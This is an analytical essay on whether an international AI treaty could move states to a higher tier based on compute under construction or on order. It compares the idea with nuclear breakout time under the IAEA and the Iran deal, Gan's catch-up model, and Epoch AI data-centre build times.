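# Moving states to a higher AI treaty tier on the basis of compute under construction or on order

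## What would it mean to move a state up a tier before it has the capability?

Some treaties give different members different duties. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 has one set of rules for states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 and another for the rest. A future treaty on artificial intelligence could similarly sort its members by AI capability and impose heavier duties on the more capable ones. A *tier* is a class of states that have the same duties under such a treaty. *Graduation* is a state's move from a lower tier to a higher one.

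Suppose a treaty has two tiers. States in the lower tier must declare their large computing sites each year. States in the upper tier must also admit resident inspectors and get approval for their biggest training runs, the long computations that produce an AI model. The threshold for the upper tier is 100,000 advanced AI chips. One member has 20,000 chips running, and a company on its territory has started building a data centre for 150,000 more. The company has ordered the chips and expects to switch them on in two years.

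If the treaty counts only running chips, this state stays in the lower tier until the new site starts up. If the treaty also counts *committed compute*, which is computing power under construction or on order, the state is already above the threshold and must accept the inspectors now, two years before there is much for them to inspect. The second rule is a *forward-looking trigger*, which moves a state up for taking a step towards a capability it does not yet have.

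### Why computing power, and in what units

Nobody can say with confidence what an AI model will be able to do until it has been trained. This leaves computing power as a proxy for capability, which would be a more natural basis for grading states. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the same reason for limiting computation. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. They would prefer a limit based on capability if anyone knew how to write one. The argument for using computing power is even stronger for a treaty meant to act early, since finished models cannot be tested before they exist.

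Computing power is also fairly easy to count, at least at large scale. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised, expensive chips, and very few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, that only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory the chips need, and that the Dutch firm ASML alone builds the most advanced lithography machines. Satellite images reliably show data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 top-end chips of the 2023 generation, mainly because of their cooling equipment, but are unreliable for smaller sites. Builders install cooling equipment and power lines before any chip runs, so large sites can be seen early enough to make a forward-looking trigger conceivable.

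Four units recur in the proposals:

- **FLOP** (floating-point operations) counts the arithmetic operations in a computation, and so measures how large a training run is.
- **FLOP/s** is the speed at which hardware performs those operations.
- An **H100-equivalent** is computing power equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. Scher and colleagues put this at 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, or about 10^15.
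- A **cluster** is a set of AI chips networked closely enough to work on one training run.

FLOP is to FLOP/s as distance is to speed. The time a training run takes is its total FLOP divided by the product of the number of chips, the speed of each chip in FLOP/s, and the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice.

However, the capability that a given number of chips represents rises each year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year as training methods improve. At that rate, a state that buys no new chips for two years can then train a model that would have needed nine times the hardware at the start. A treaty that sets its threshold in chips would therefore have to keep lowering it to match the same level of capability.

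### From plan to finished model

A treaty could move a state up a tier at any of several events between the first plan for a cluster and a trained model.

| Event | What exists afterwards | Trigger placed here |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | A stated intention, perhaps with a size and a date | Forward-looking |
| Permit | Legal permission to build | Forward-looking |
| Ground-breaking | A building site | Forward-looking |
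| Chip order | A contract for hardware | Forward-looking |
| Export licence | The supplier state's consent, if the chips come from abroad | Forward-looking |
| Delivery | Chips on site, not yet running | Forward-looking |
| Power-on | A working cluster | Present-state |
| Training run | A model in the making | Present-state |
| Finished model | A system that people can test and use | Backward-looking |

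The stages of a project don't always happen in the same sequence. A company may order chips before it has a permit, and a large site may start up hall by hall, so that part of it is running while the rest is still being built. Compute counts as committed from ground-breaking or the chip order, whichever comes first, until power-on. An announcement or a permit alone doesn't count, because it commits nobody to very much.

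A backward-looking trigger applies after a result has occurred, as with the Non-Proliferation Treaty's cut-off date, which depends on an explosion that has already taken place. A present-state trigger depends on what a state is running today. How to classify a rule that applies when a cluster is powered on depends on the meaning of "the capability". If it means a dangerous model, the rule is forward-looking, because a working cluster is only a step towards one. The rule is present-state if "the capability" means the ability to train such a model, since the state acquires that ability at power-on. The table uses the second meaning because the proposals for AI agreements mostly regulate the means of training.

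### What the proposals for AI agreements measure

The MIRI draft, published in November 2025, is among the most detailed of these proposals. It contains treaty articles with numerical limits for a coalition led by the United States and China. The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs an advance report with the code, the data and an estimate of the computation, and then written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. A separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement. These limits are low enough that the ban would have ruled out DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025 and took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

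The proposal limits hardware as well as training. Any set of chips above 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be kept in a facility that the state has declared and that inspectors can enter. Scher and colleagues chose this number by calculating how long clusters of various sizes would take to reach the proposal's training thresholds, assuming 8-bit arithmetic (about twice as fast as 16-bit) and chips that achieve half their top speed. The table below gives their rounded results. The last column applies the same arithmetic to 10^27 FLOP, a threshold that some other proposals use.

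| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | 320 years |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | 117 days |

Much of the disagreement about timing comes from different assumptions about the ban threshold. If the ban is set at 10^24 FLOP, a cluster of 100,000 chips could break it within hours of being switched on, so moving the state up a tier at that point would give no useful warning. The same cluster would need nearly four months to reach 10^27 FLOP, which leaves time for at least some kinds of response.

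Under the draft, the coalition's technical body would probably learn of a large chip purchase when the sale took place, even if the cluster did not exist yet, and would certainly know where the chips went. The article on chip production has the technical body follow every new chip through fabrication, sale and transfer until it is installed in a declared cluster. The article on chip consolidation gives each state 120 days to gather its larger clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of them, which it must then update at least every 90 days. Anyone who wants to move AI chips must give the technical body 14 days' notice and wait for its approval.

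All of these duties attach to chips, though, and none to buildings. Neither article obliges a state to declare a data centre that is planned, permitted or half built. An empty hall with a new substation beside it falls outside the definition of a cluster. Once the chips arrive in their crates, the definition probably does apply, since it covers any set of chips in one place above the limit and does not ask whether they are switched on. (The draft even treats broken chips as working ones until someone certifies their destruction.)

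The draft has two other provisions that address future capability. It lets the coalition's Executive Council cap the yearly output of AI chips, so that no state can build up the capacity to develop superintelligence quickly after leaving. It also allows "Protective Actions", which range from sabotage to military strikes, against a state that "imminently intends" to carry out prohibited work. But it has little to cover the more ordinary case of a large data centre being built openly.

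The draft has little need for a forward-looking trigger, because it monitors every cluster above 16 chips in every member state, whichever member is about to grow. It also has no tiers in the sense used here. The United States and China sit on the Executive Council, other members do not, and non-members may not have the chips at all, but a state's place among these groups depends on its membership and bargaining power rather than on how much hardware it has. A treaty needs a forward-looking trigger only if it is more lenient with smaller states, because someone then has to notice when one of them is about to become large.

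Other proposals leave the same gap. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight, including the MIRI draft, and find that four name no thresholds. The other four would ban training starting at 10^24 FLOP (the MIRI draft), 10^25 (Al Ramiah and colleagues) or 10^27 (Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre). The last two also limit hardware speed. Miotti and colleagues would require a licence from 10^17 FLOP/s and ban anything above 10^19, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Aguirre would set both limits ten times higher, which puts his ban at about 100,000 H100-equivalents.

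Limits on a cluster's computing speed come closest to a forward-looking rule, because they apply to what the cluster could do, even if nobody has trained anything on it yet. But they still measure hardware that exists. None of the thresholds in the comparison uses committed compute, and none grades states, since they all apply to a training run or a set of machines, wherever it may be. A treaty with tiers would need a further rule for grading states by their machines. The choice of rule matters because ten separate clusters of 10,000 chips have the same total as one cluster of 100,000, but only the single cluster can use all its chips for one training run.

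Governments are nowhere near negotiating such details. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency, reports that Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for AI incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that the two sides are to share testing methods. After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue on AI governance, neither of which can bind states. Officials have not described any ranking of states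 by computing power in these talks.

The argument for moving a state up early is that other states may have no time to respond if they wait until its compute is switched on. Inspectors need equipment, a place to work and an agreement on access, and a large cluster could finish a prohibited run before these were in place. A state that meant to cheat could also stay lawfully in the lower tier until inspections would come too late to stop it.

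A state moved up a tier because of planned compute may never get that compute. Companies announce sites they never build, permits lapse, and suppliers cancel orders. The state would then bear the burdens of the upper tier, including foreign inspectors, without having the capability.

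## What is breakout time, and does it justify acting early?

Breakout time is how long a state would need to reach a prohibited capability after deciding to pursue it. The term comes from nuclear policy, where the capability is usually having enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. The case for moving a state to a higher tier early rests on other states needing time to react, and breakout time is the most developed attempt to estimate how much time they have.

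### Significant quantities and detection goals

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear plants in states that have promised not to make weapons. Its inspectors can't treat every small loss of material as a possible bomb, so they work with a *significant quantity*, which the IAEA defines as the approximate amount of material that could be enough to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Uranium is highly enriched if at least 20% of it is uranium-235, compared with 0.7% in natural uranium.

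The agency also estimates *conversion time*, how long a state would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a bomb. The agency assumes the worst case, in which the state already has the workshops, has tested the process, and has finished every other part of the weapon. An earlier edition of the IAEA glossary gives goals for how quickly a diversion of each material should be detected, and these goals determine how often inspectors visit.

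| Starting material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in unirradiated compounds or mixtures | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, inside irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The one-month goal is hard to defend, as Cochran (2005) pointed out in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. A state that diverted the metal could finish the parts in ten days, so inspectors could meet their goal and still be three weeks late. Cochran checked the ten days against 1945, when Los Alamos made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. A month is also too short for diplomacy. Detection helps only if there is time to act on it, and a month would barely give the agency's staff time to write a report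 for their board, let alone give the board time to take it to the UN Security Council.

### A year's notice in Iran

Diplomats built the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), around breakout time, which is how long Iran would need to produce the material for a bomb. Before an interim agreement in 2013, that was about two to three months, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020). Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020) reports that American negotiators had instructions to secure a one-year breakout time that would last at least ten years.

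The negotiators had four things to bargain over, according to the advocacy institute JINSA (2022): the size of Iran's uranium stock, how far Iran had enriched it, the number of centrifuges, and their efficiency. (A centrifuge spins uranium gas to raise its share of uranium-235.) The deal let Iran enrich uranium with 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, the IR-1, for ten years. For fifteen years, Iran could keep no more than 300 kg of uranium gas, enriched to no more than 3.67%.

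The arithmetic is a division. Enrichment experts measure effort in separative work units, and a fact sheet that the Washington Institute, a think tank, published during the talks puts the effort for one significant quantity at about 5,000 units, starting from natural uranium. An IR-1 delivered between 0.75 and 1 unit a year. So:

breakout time = work needed ÷ (number of centrifuges × yearly output of each)

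Breakout would take between six and seven months with the 9,000 centrifuges Iran was running at the time, if each delivered one separative work unit a year. With 5,060 centrifuges it would take just under twelve months, or nearly sixteen if each delivered only 0.75 units. The official figure of about a year is therefore plausible, but it depends on how well the centrifuges run.

Breakout time also depends on the stock of enriched uranium. Iran's uranium at 3.5% would have cut the time with 9,000 centrifuges to about three months, because most of the work is in the early stages of enrichment. Enriching uranium to 20% takes about 90% of the work needed to reach weapons grade. Defense One notes that negotiators could allow a larger stock in return for fewer centrifuges. In a second analysis, the Washington Institute calculated a breakout time of seven to eight months with 6,500 centrifuges and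 500 kg of stock, and asked what assumptions lay behind the US goal of one year.

Critics commonly object that breakout time covers only one part of one route to a bomb. The calculation assumes that Iran would use its declared plants, which inspectors monitor. US intelligence agencies thought Iran was more likely to use secret plants, which the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* calls "sneak-out". Using only secret plants would be slower, because Iran would have fewer machines there, but the work might go unobserved.

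The calculation also ends once Iran has enough enriched uranium gas for one bomb. Iran would still have to turn the gas into metal, shape the core, assemble the weapon and fit it to a missile. Former US officials have estimated that this would take about a year, and a leaked Israeli assessment from 2020 estimated six months for the material and two years for the bomb. A state would also gain little by breaking out for a single untested weapon. Secret plants would leave other states with less time than the headline figure implies, while the work of building a weapon would leave them with more.

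Breakout time also doesn't measure intent. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in May 2019, after the United States had left it, and by June 2020 estimates of its breakout time had fallen from twelve months to between three and six. Yet the State Department reported that same month that Iran was not doing the key work of designing a weapon. The Arms Control Association concluded that breakout time measures what a state could do, and that a shorter time doesn't show that the state has decided to do it. A trigger based on committed compute has the same limitation, because it can show that a state will soon have 150,000 more chips but not what the state wants them for.

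### Warning time against response time

Whether a breakout time of one year is long or short depends on how quickly others can detect the breakout and respond. The Washington think tank CNAS defined Iran's "breakout capability" as the ability to produce weapon material so fast, or so secretly, that others could not detect it and respond in time. American law contains a similar test. Under *42 USC 2160*, officials who decide whether another country may reprocess certain nuclear fuel must give foremost consideration to whether the United States would get timely warning of a diversion, well before the material could become a weapon.

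Applied to AI, the comparison needs two quantities. *Warning time* is the time between an observable event, such as the start of construction, and the capability it leads to. *Response time* is the time others need to detect the event, decide what to do and put oversight in place. The rule for graduation is then:

**An event is early enough to serve as a trigger only if its warning time is at least as long as the response time.**

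Breakout time is the warning time others would have if they learned of a state's decision to break out as soon as it was made. In practice they learn later, so the time it takes to detect the decision should count as part of the time needed to respond.

Consider again the state with 20,000 chips running and a site for 150,000 more, due to start up two years after ground-breaking. Suppose lower-tier states declare their large sites once a year, so the treaty's inspectorate may learn of the new site up to 12 months late. If members then need 3 months to decide on graduation and 6 months to agree on access and install equipment, the response takes up to 21 months. Ground-breaking gives 24 months' warning, which leaves 3 months to spare. The chips arrive perhaps 3 months before start-up, which is far too late to begin responding.

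Now suppose the company builds the site in 12 months. A trigger at ground-breaking would come 9 months too late, because waiting for the annual declaration could take up all 12 months of warning. If the state had to report ground-breaking within a month, the response time would drop to 10 months and the trigger would work again. In this case, a low-burden reporting duty can help as much as a much earlier trigger.

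The example treats a working cluster as the capability. If the relevant capability is instead a finished model, the training run adds to the warning time, but only under a high threshold. At the chip speeds Scher and colleagues assume, the new site would need about 78 days to reach 10^27 FLOP.

People disagree about how long a response takes, even for a country as closely studied as Iran. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* treats a breakout of about four weeks as too fast to stop. JINSA sets the danger threshold at two months. In the U.S. *Senate Hearing 113-677*, held during the negotiations, one speaker doubted that even a year was enough, since by then only military action would be quick enough to matter. Much of this disagreement is about which response people have in mind. An air strike takes less preparation than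 sanctions, which need other governments to join in and then need time to do economic harm. Graduation is also slower than an air strike, because it requires foreign inspectors to work inside a company's data centre with the host state's cooperation, which seems more likely to take months than weeks.

The rule tests only whether an event comes early enough. An announcement gives the longest warning and passes easily, but the project may never be built. Projects that are further along are more likely to be finished, so a treaty should normally use the latest event that passes as its trigger.

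A treaty could also change either the breakout time or the response time. Members could agree on access, equipment and inspectors' privileges when they join, years before anyone needs them. If this cut the response time to a few weeks, moving a state to the higher tier when its chips are delivered might be early enough. Breakout reasoning therefore supports acting early only to the extent that the response is slow, and even then it supports only an early start on preparing for oversight. Whether the state must take on the upper tier's full duties when that preparation begins is a separate question.

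### What AI writers have done with the idea

The most detailed treatment, *Agreements Have a Clock* by the economist Li Gan (2026), models a pause between two countries, a leader whose AI can automate machine learning engineering and a follower six months behind. Both stop capabilities research but keep adding chips, and computing power keeps doubling every six months. Gan asks how long the follower would need to reach the leader's frozen level if it secretly resumed research, and this *catch-up time* is a breakout time for AI.

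At the start of the pause it is 12 months, twice the follower's lag. The follower gets ahead in two ways, through its own research and through *diffusion*, which is what it learns from the leader's more advanced work. Diffusion supplies 81% of its initial progress. But each month diffusion closes only a fixed share of the remaining gap (about 10.6%), so it fades as the follower approaches a leader that is standing still. In a simplified version with constant research speed, the catch-up time is

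T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + u)

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops.

The capability gap stays the same during the pause, but the catch-up time shrinks because a follower that begins cheating later has the same models and more chips. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of research, so research capacity doubles each year as compute quadruples.

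| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Findings per month needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 |

The last column comes from the game-theoretic half of the paper. Monitoring finds proof of cheating at random times, on average *m* times a month. A finding is useful only if it arrives within the response window *w*, which Gan sets equal to the catch-up time minus any delay in restarting the leader's own programme. The chance that cheating goes undetected for the whole window is then e^(−mw).

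Gan gives each country a payoff of 1.0 from an open race, 2.5 from cooperation and 3.2 from a breakout that nobody answers. Cooperation therefore adds a certain 1.5 to the race payoff. Undetected cheating adds 2.2, but a country caught cheating ends up in the race and gains nothing. The chance of escaping detection is e^(−mw), where *m* is the level of monitoring and *w* is the window in months. Cheating is no better than cooperating when e^(−mw) × 2.2 is at most 1.5, which requires *mw* to be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating, so *m* can be at most 0.0556. The shortest window that satisfies both conditions, which Gan calls the critical window, is 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, or 6.89 months. The catch-up time falls below this at month 18.9, and from then on the monitoring needed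 to deter cheating would lower each country's payoff by more than cooperation adds.

The date should not be taken as a forecast. Gan says that no evidence guides the values behind the payoffs, and the monitoring cost is also illustrative. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also fixes the leader's own window at 12 months and assumes that the leader can restart without delay. Either a two-month restart delay or compute doubling every three months would alone move the date from month 18.9 to 10.9. Halving the monitoring cost extends the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents any agreement from starting. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too fast for an agreement to hold even on the first day.

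Deterrence is also a fairly weak standard in this model, since a breakout at the threshold would still succeed 68% of the time. In Gan's main example, a follower that overtakes the paused leader still loses the longer race after the leader restarts, so cheating is worthwhile only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

That the window shrinks is more certain than the date, because it shrinks in every variant that has a window to begin with. Iran's breakout time was also expected to shrink under the nuclear deal. The Institute for Science and International Security (2016) estimated that it would fall to four months by year 13, as Iran brought in better centrifuges that the deal allowed.

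Gan's shrinking window is the best argument in this literature for considering unused compute when deciding whether a state should graduate. Two states could keep the same models for two years while the time available to respond fell by half. A treaty that graded them by their finished models would leave both in the same tier. The change would show up in their chips, and earlier in their orders for chips. Gan's example is also an argument against any fixed standard, because a detection system that takes ten months is fast enough when the pause begins but too slow a year later. Gan doesn't propose an early trigger, though. Gan's remedies are cheaper monitoring, a faster response and a shared commitment to safety research, none of which limits the growth of compute.

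Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, uses build times to decide how much notice a state should give before leaving a treaty that caps training compute. Finke imagines an outsider that has acquired enough chips for a training run at the cap and is starting to build a data centre to house them. Members need to be able to leave the treaty in time to stay ahead. The fastest planned build for a gigawatt-scale site is 12 months, and the fastest completed build of a frontier data centre took about 4, so Finke recommends a notice period of 4 months. This is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 existing agreements.

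The reasoning applies the warning-time rule to another setting, with ground-breaking as the event and the notice period as the members' response. Finke bases the warning on the fastest build on record. A treaty with a forward-looking trigger would have to be similarly cautious, since using the average build time would make it act too late in about half of all cases. But the notice period is only as long as the fastest build. If members take a month to notice the building site, the period ends a month after the outsider's cluster could be ready, and the only extra time they have is the length of the outsider's training run. Finke also assumes that build times will not fall and that members cannot reliably predict or prevent an outsider's growth. Tracking chip sales would relax the second assumption, because members would learn of the chips before construction began.

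The MIRI draft is concerned with chips that already exist. Scher and colleagues concede that leaving them in place may make breakout time too short, because a state that decided to break the agreement could start at once. If the coalition decommissioned the chips and the factories that make them, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues still chose to allow chips so that people could keep using current AI, and they say they are optimistic that strong verification and the political will to enforce the agreement would be enough.

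That reply concerns response time but includes no estimate of it. A large cluster could break the training limit within hours, and no inspectorate can respond that fast unless its staff are already in the building or can switch the chips off remotely. A forward-looking trigger can't solve this problem once a cluster is running. It helps only beforehand, while the cluster is on order or under construction.

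An advocate of a pause suggested in September 2026 that negotiators copy the Iranian design. They would set the permitted level of AI so that a skilled and well-funded team would still need two to three years to reach dangerous capabilities, and lower that level if new methods brought the danger closer. The target is deliberately generous because estimates of AI progress are so uncertain that a supposed three years might turn out to be one, which is about the least that governments need. But the same advocate thinks AI may be only one to two years from fully automating its own research, so meeting the target would mean destroying some models that companies already have.

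### How far chips resemble centrifuges

Very large AI clusters are harder to hide than centrifuge plants. A centrifuge plant that could make 25 kg of highly enriched uranium a year would need less than 100 kilowatts of power and about 500 square metres of floor, according to an analysis that Cochran quotes. A cluster of 100,000 chips needs roughly a thousand times as much power. Sneak-out is therefore a weaker objection to breakout estimates for very large clusters than it was for Iran, but it applies in full if a treaty also has to cover clusters of a few hundred chips.

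The other differences mostly make the AI case harder. The most obvious is that a data centre can use the same chips to serve customers and to train a prohibited model. Civilian and military uses of uranium are easier to tell apart, because power reactors don't run on weapons-grade material, so a state that enriches that far shows that it wants more than reactor fuel. In principle, breakout time can still apply to lawful hardware. Iran's centrifuges were lawful, and inspectors watched how Iran used them. But the nuclear industry is small. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) puts nuclear energy sales at 0.4% of gross world product, and the cost of interruptions from inspections at about 0.002%. If AI becomes a much larger part of the economy, triggering inspections for every large new site will affect far more ordinary business.

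Unlike enriched uranium, which doesn't help enrich more uranium, a better AI model also helps researchers build its successor faster. In Gan's scenario, the first half of the progress from automated coding to AI that outperforms top human experts takes about 15 months at full speed, and the second half takes about 3. A breakout time measured at the start would therefore be badly misleading near the end.

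A treaty can allow for AI speeding up its own development by adding a safety margin, as in the proposal for two to three years. Warning time that starts when construction begins is also partly protected, because a company still has to pour concrete and connect a substation however capable its models are. AI shortens the research after a data centre powers on more than the construction before it, which favours triggers tied to physical events over triggers tied to what the latest model can do.

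Better algorithms are a more serious problem for this kind of trigger. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the 20,000 chips that the example state already runs can do after two years what would have taken 180,000 at the start. That is well above the original threshold of 100,000, even if the new data centre never opens, and inspectors would have no building site, permit or delivery to notice. Progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, which equals around two years of normal progress.

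Treaty members can lower the threshold on a schedule to account for steady progress in algorithms, but not for sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on algorithms. The Iran deal similarly restricted research on better centrifuges, but AI research needs no special facilities, and a limit on it would be much harder to verify. Without such a limit, a trigger based on compute under construction or on order warns only of growth in hardware.

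Finally, nobody has agreed on a significant quantity of compute, so warning time has no defined endpoint. Baker assumes, for the sake of calculation, that a violation would take 10,000 AI chips running for a year. If these were H100s at the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, they would perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is about 300 times the limit in the MIRI draft and a third of the 10^27 in other proposals. A cluster of 100,000 chips could do the same amount of computation in about five weeks. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because, as they acknowledge, nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous.

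The nuclear figure was a convention too. An advisory group proposed it in 1977 as a provisional guideline for planning inspections, and Cochran argues that the quantities for weapons-usable material are too high by a factor of about eight. Inspectors have still used them for decades. This precedent supports setting a treaty number without scientific certainty, but it only partly applies to AI. The physics of a bomb does not change from year to year, and it limits expert disagreement to a factor of about eight. The proposals for AI differ by a factor of a thousand, and whichever number negotiators chose would be out of date within a year or two. They would also need to agree on a procedure for revising it, or the warning time they calculated at signing would soon be wrong.

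## How long does it take to get from a building site to a trained model?

Companies that build the largest AI data centres have taken between four months and nearly three years to get from the first work on a site to running chips. Training a model as large as the biggest known today then takes months on a 2024 cluster and about a week on the newest. Most of the warning other states could get therefore comes from the construction period, which varies greatly between builders.

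The best public record of build times is a database of 99 data centres kept by Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute. The dates below come from its pages on *Colossus 1*, *Colossus 2*, *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* and *Meta Hyperion*. The opening date for Fairwater Wisconsin comes from Epoch AI's June 2026 list of site capacities.

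| Site | First work | First large phase running | Months | 1 GW for the whole site (months from first work) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Tennessee | Apr 2024 | Sep 2024 | 4 | Not planned |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | Feb 2025 | Oct 2025 | 8 | By Jun 2026 (16) |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | May 2024 | Sep 2025 | 16 | Nov 2026 (29) |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Feb 2024 | Jun 2025 | 16 | Mar 2026 (25) |
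| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Apr 2023 | Oct 2025 | 30 | Not yet |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Jul 2023 | Apr 2026 | 33 | Not yet |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Dec 2024 | Jan 2028 (projected) | 36 | Jan 2028 (36, projected) |

The last column involves a conversion because Epoch's site pages give *IT power*, the power available to servers and networking, while a site's total power also includes cooling and other overheads. To get total power, Epoch AI's *Methodology* normally multiplies IT power by 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and by 1.4 for other builders.

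Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) gave a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to 1 GW, based partly on projections. The one-year figure was xAI's own target for Colossus 2, which took between 13 and 16 months. Epoch also named five sites that would probably reach 1 GW between January and July 2026. By the conversion above, three of them reached it roughly two to four months late, and the other two, Atlanta and Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, had still not reached it in November 2026.

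The fastest case was a conversion. In April 2024, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began refitting a former Electrolux factory in Memphis, and by early September it had 100,000 H100s running there. xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* puts the build at 122 days, against the 24 months that the company had been told to expect, and the doubling to 200,000 chips at another 92. (The company also counts 276 days from ground-breaking to the full 200,000, so about two months must have passed between the two efforts.)

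An existing building shortens the warning because the builder doesn't have to clear land or put up a roof, the stages easiest to see in satellite images. At the factory, the first sign in Epoch's record is a new road. Inspectors who missed it would have had to wait for cooling and power equipment, which arrives late. Meta also skips slow stages of construction by putting chips in weatherproof tents. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), a satellite-monitoring company's review of 138 American projects, ranks one of these tent projects as the fastest, with the first structures up eight weeks after land clearing. Meta combines tents with ordinary buildings and rented halls at its Prometheus site (Epoch AI, *Meta Prometheus*).

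### How Epoch AI dates a site

Epoch AI records three milestones. The first is the start of construction, marked by the first visible land clearing or building work, which researchers confirm from satellite images or local permits. The second is first operation, marked by the earliest sign of a live electrical load or of a finished building with cooling and power equipment in place. The third is the earliest date on which the whole site can draw 1 GW.

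Satellite images can't show chips under a roof, so Epoch assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, which allows time to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network. If cooling or power equipment is still missing after 150 days, Epoch waits until there is evidence of it. 150 days is often too short. At New Carlisle, Epoch waited more than seven months after roofing before it counted buildings 8 to 11 as operating, and it added four months to the 150 days for buildings 17 and 18 because their cooling units were unfinished.

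Researchers also use smaller clues. At Abilene in September 2025, rows of parked cars beside the first building suggested that it was finished, while trucks and construction equipment still surrounded the second. Such judgements can be wrong by weeks. Epoch estimated that Abilene's third and fourth buildings were running by 23 May 2026. However, *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, by Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects, cites a press release from the developer, Crusoe, as evidence that both buildings were still offline in June.

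The start date is fairly precise when the sky is clear, because free low-resolution satellite images arrive about every three days. Differences in how sources define the start matter more. Epoch dates New Carlisle from land clearing in February 2024, but DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) dates construction from September 2024, seven months later. For the first buildings at Abilene, Epoch counts 16 months and Cleanview counts 12, because Cleanview starts from vertical construction.

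The end date has the same problem. According to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*, the analysis firm SemiAnalysis credited xAI with reaching 200 MW at Colossus 2 in six months. Epoch's images from that time show enough chillers to cool 200 MW, but the gas turbines were not fully connected. Epoch dates the start of operation to October, about six weeks later.

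Estimates of data center size are rougher. Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It put Prometheus at about 760,000 H100-equivalents in June 2026 and at 536,000 in October. Its database is also updated some time after companies announce progress. Oracle said on 10 September 2026 that six of Abilene's eight buildings were ready, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* list the increase under 28 October. A treaty body that relied on public sources could expect similar delays.

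It would also miss sites. Epoch estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Most of the sites it lists are in the United States, where local governments often publish permits online. SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?* reports that about 10 GW of American capacity came online by June 2026, and that 5.3 GW of it belonged to projects that were not in the database the previous September. Anyone using the database that September would have had no warning of roughly half the capacity, and later updates would have given them less than ten months' notice. SynMax sells the monitoring that it says solves this problem, so the figure deserves some caution.

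### What sets the pace

The slowest step is usually getting power. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) gives 18 to 24 months as the time to build the shell in most American markets and four years as the average wait for power. Cleanview reports that the wait for a grid connection in Northern Virginia grew from two years to as many as seven.

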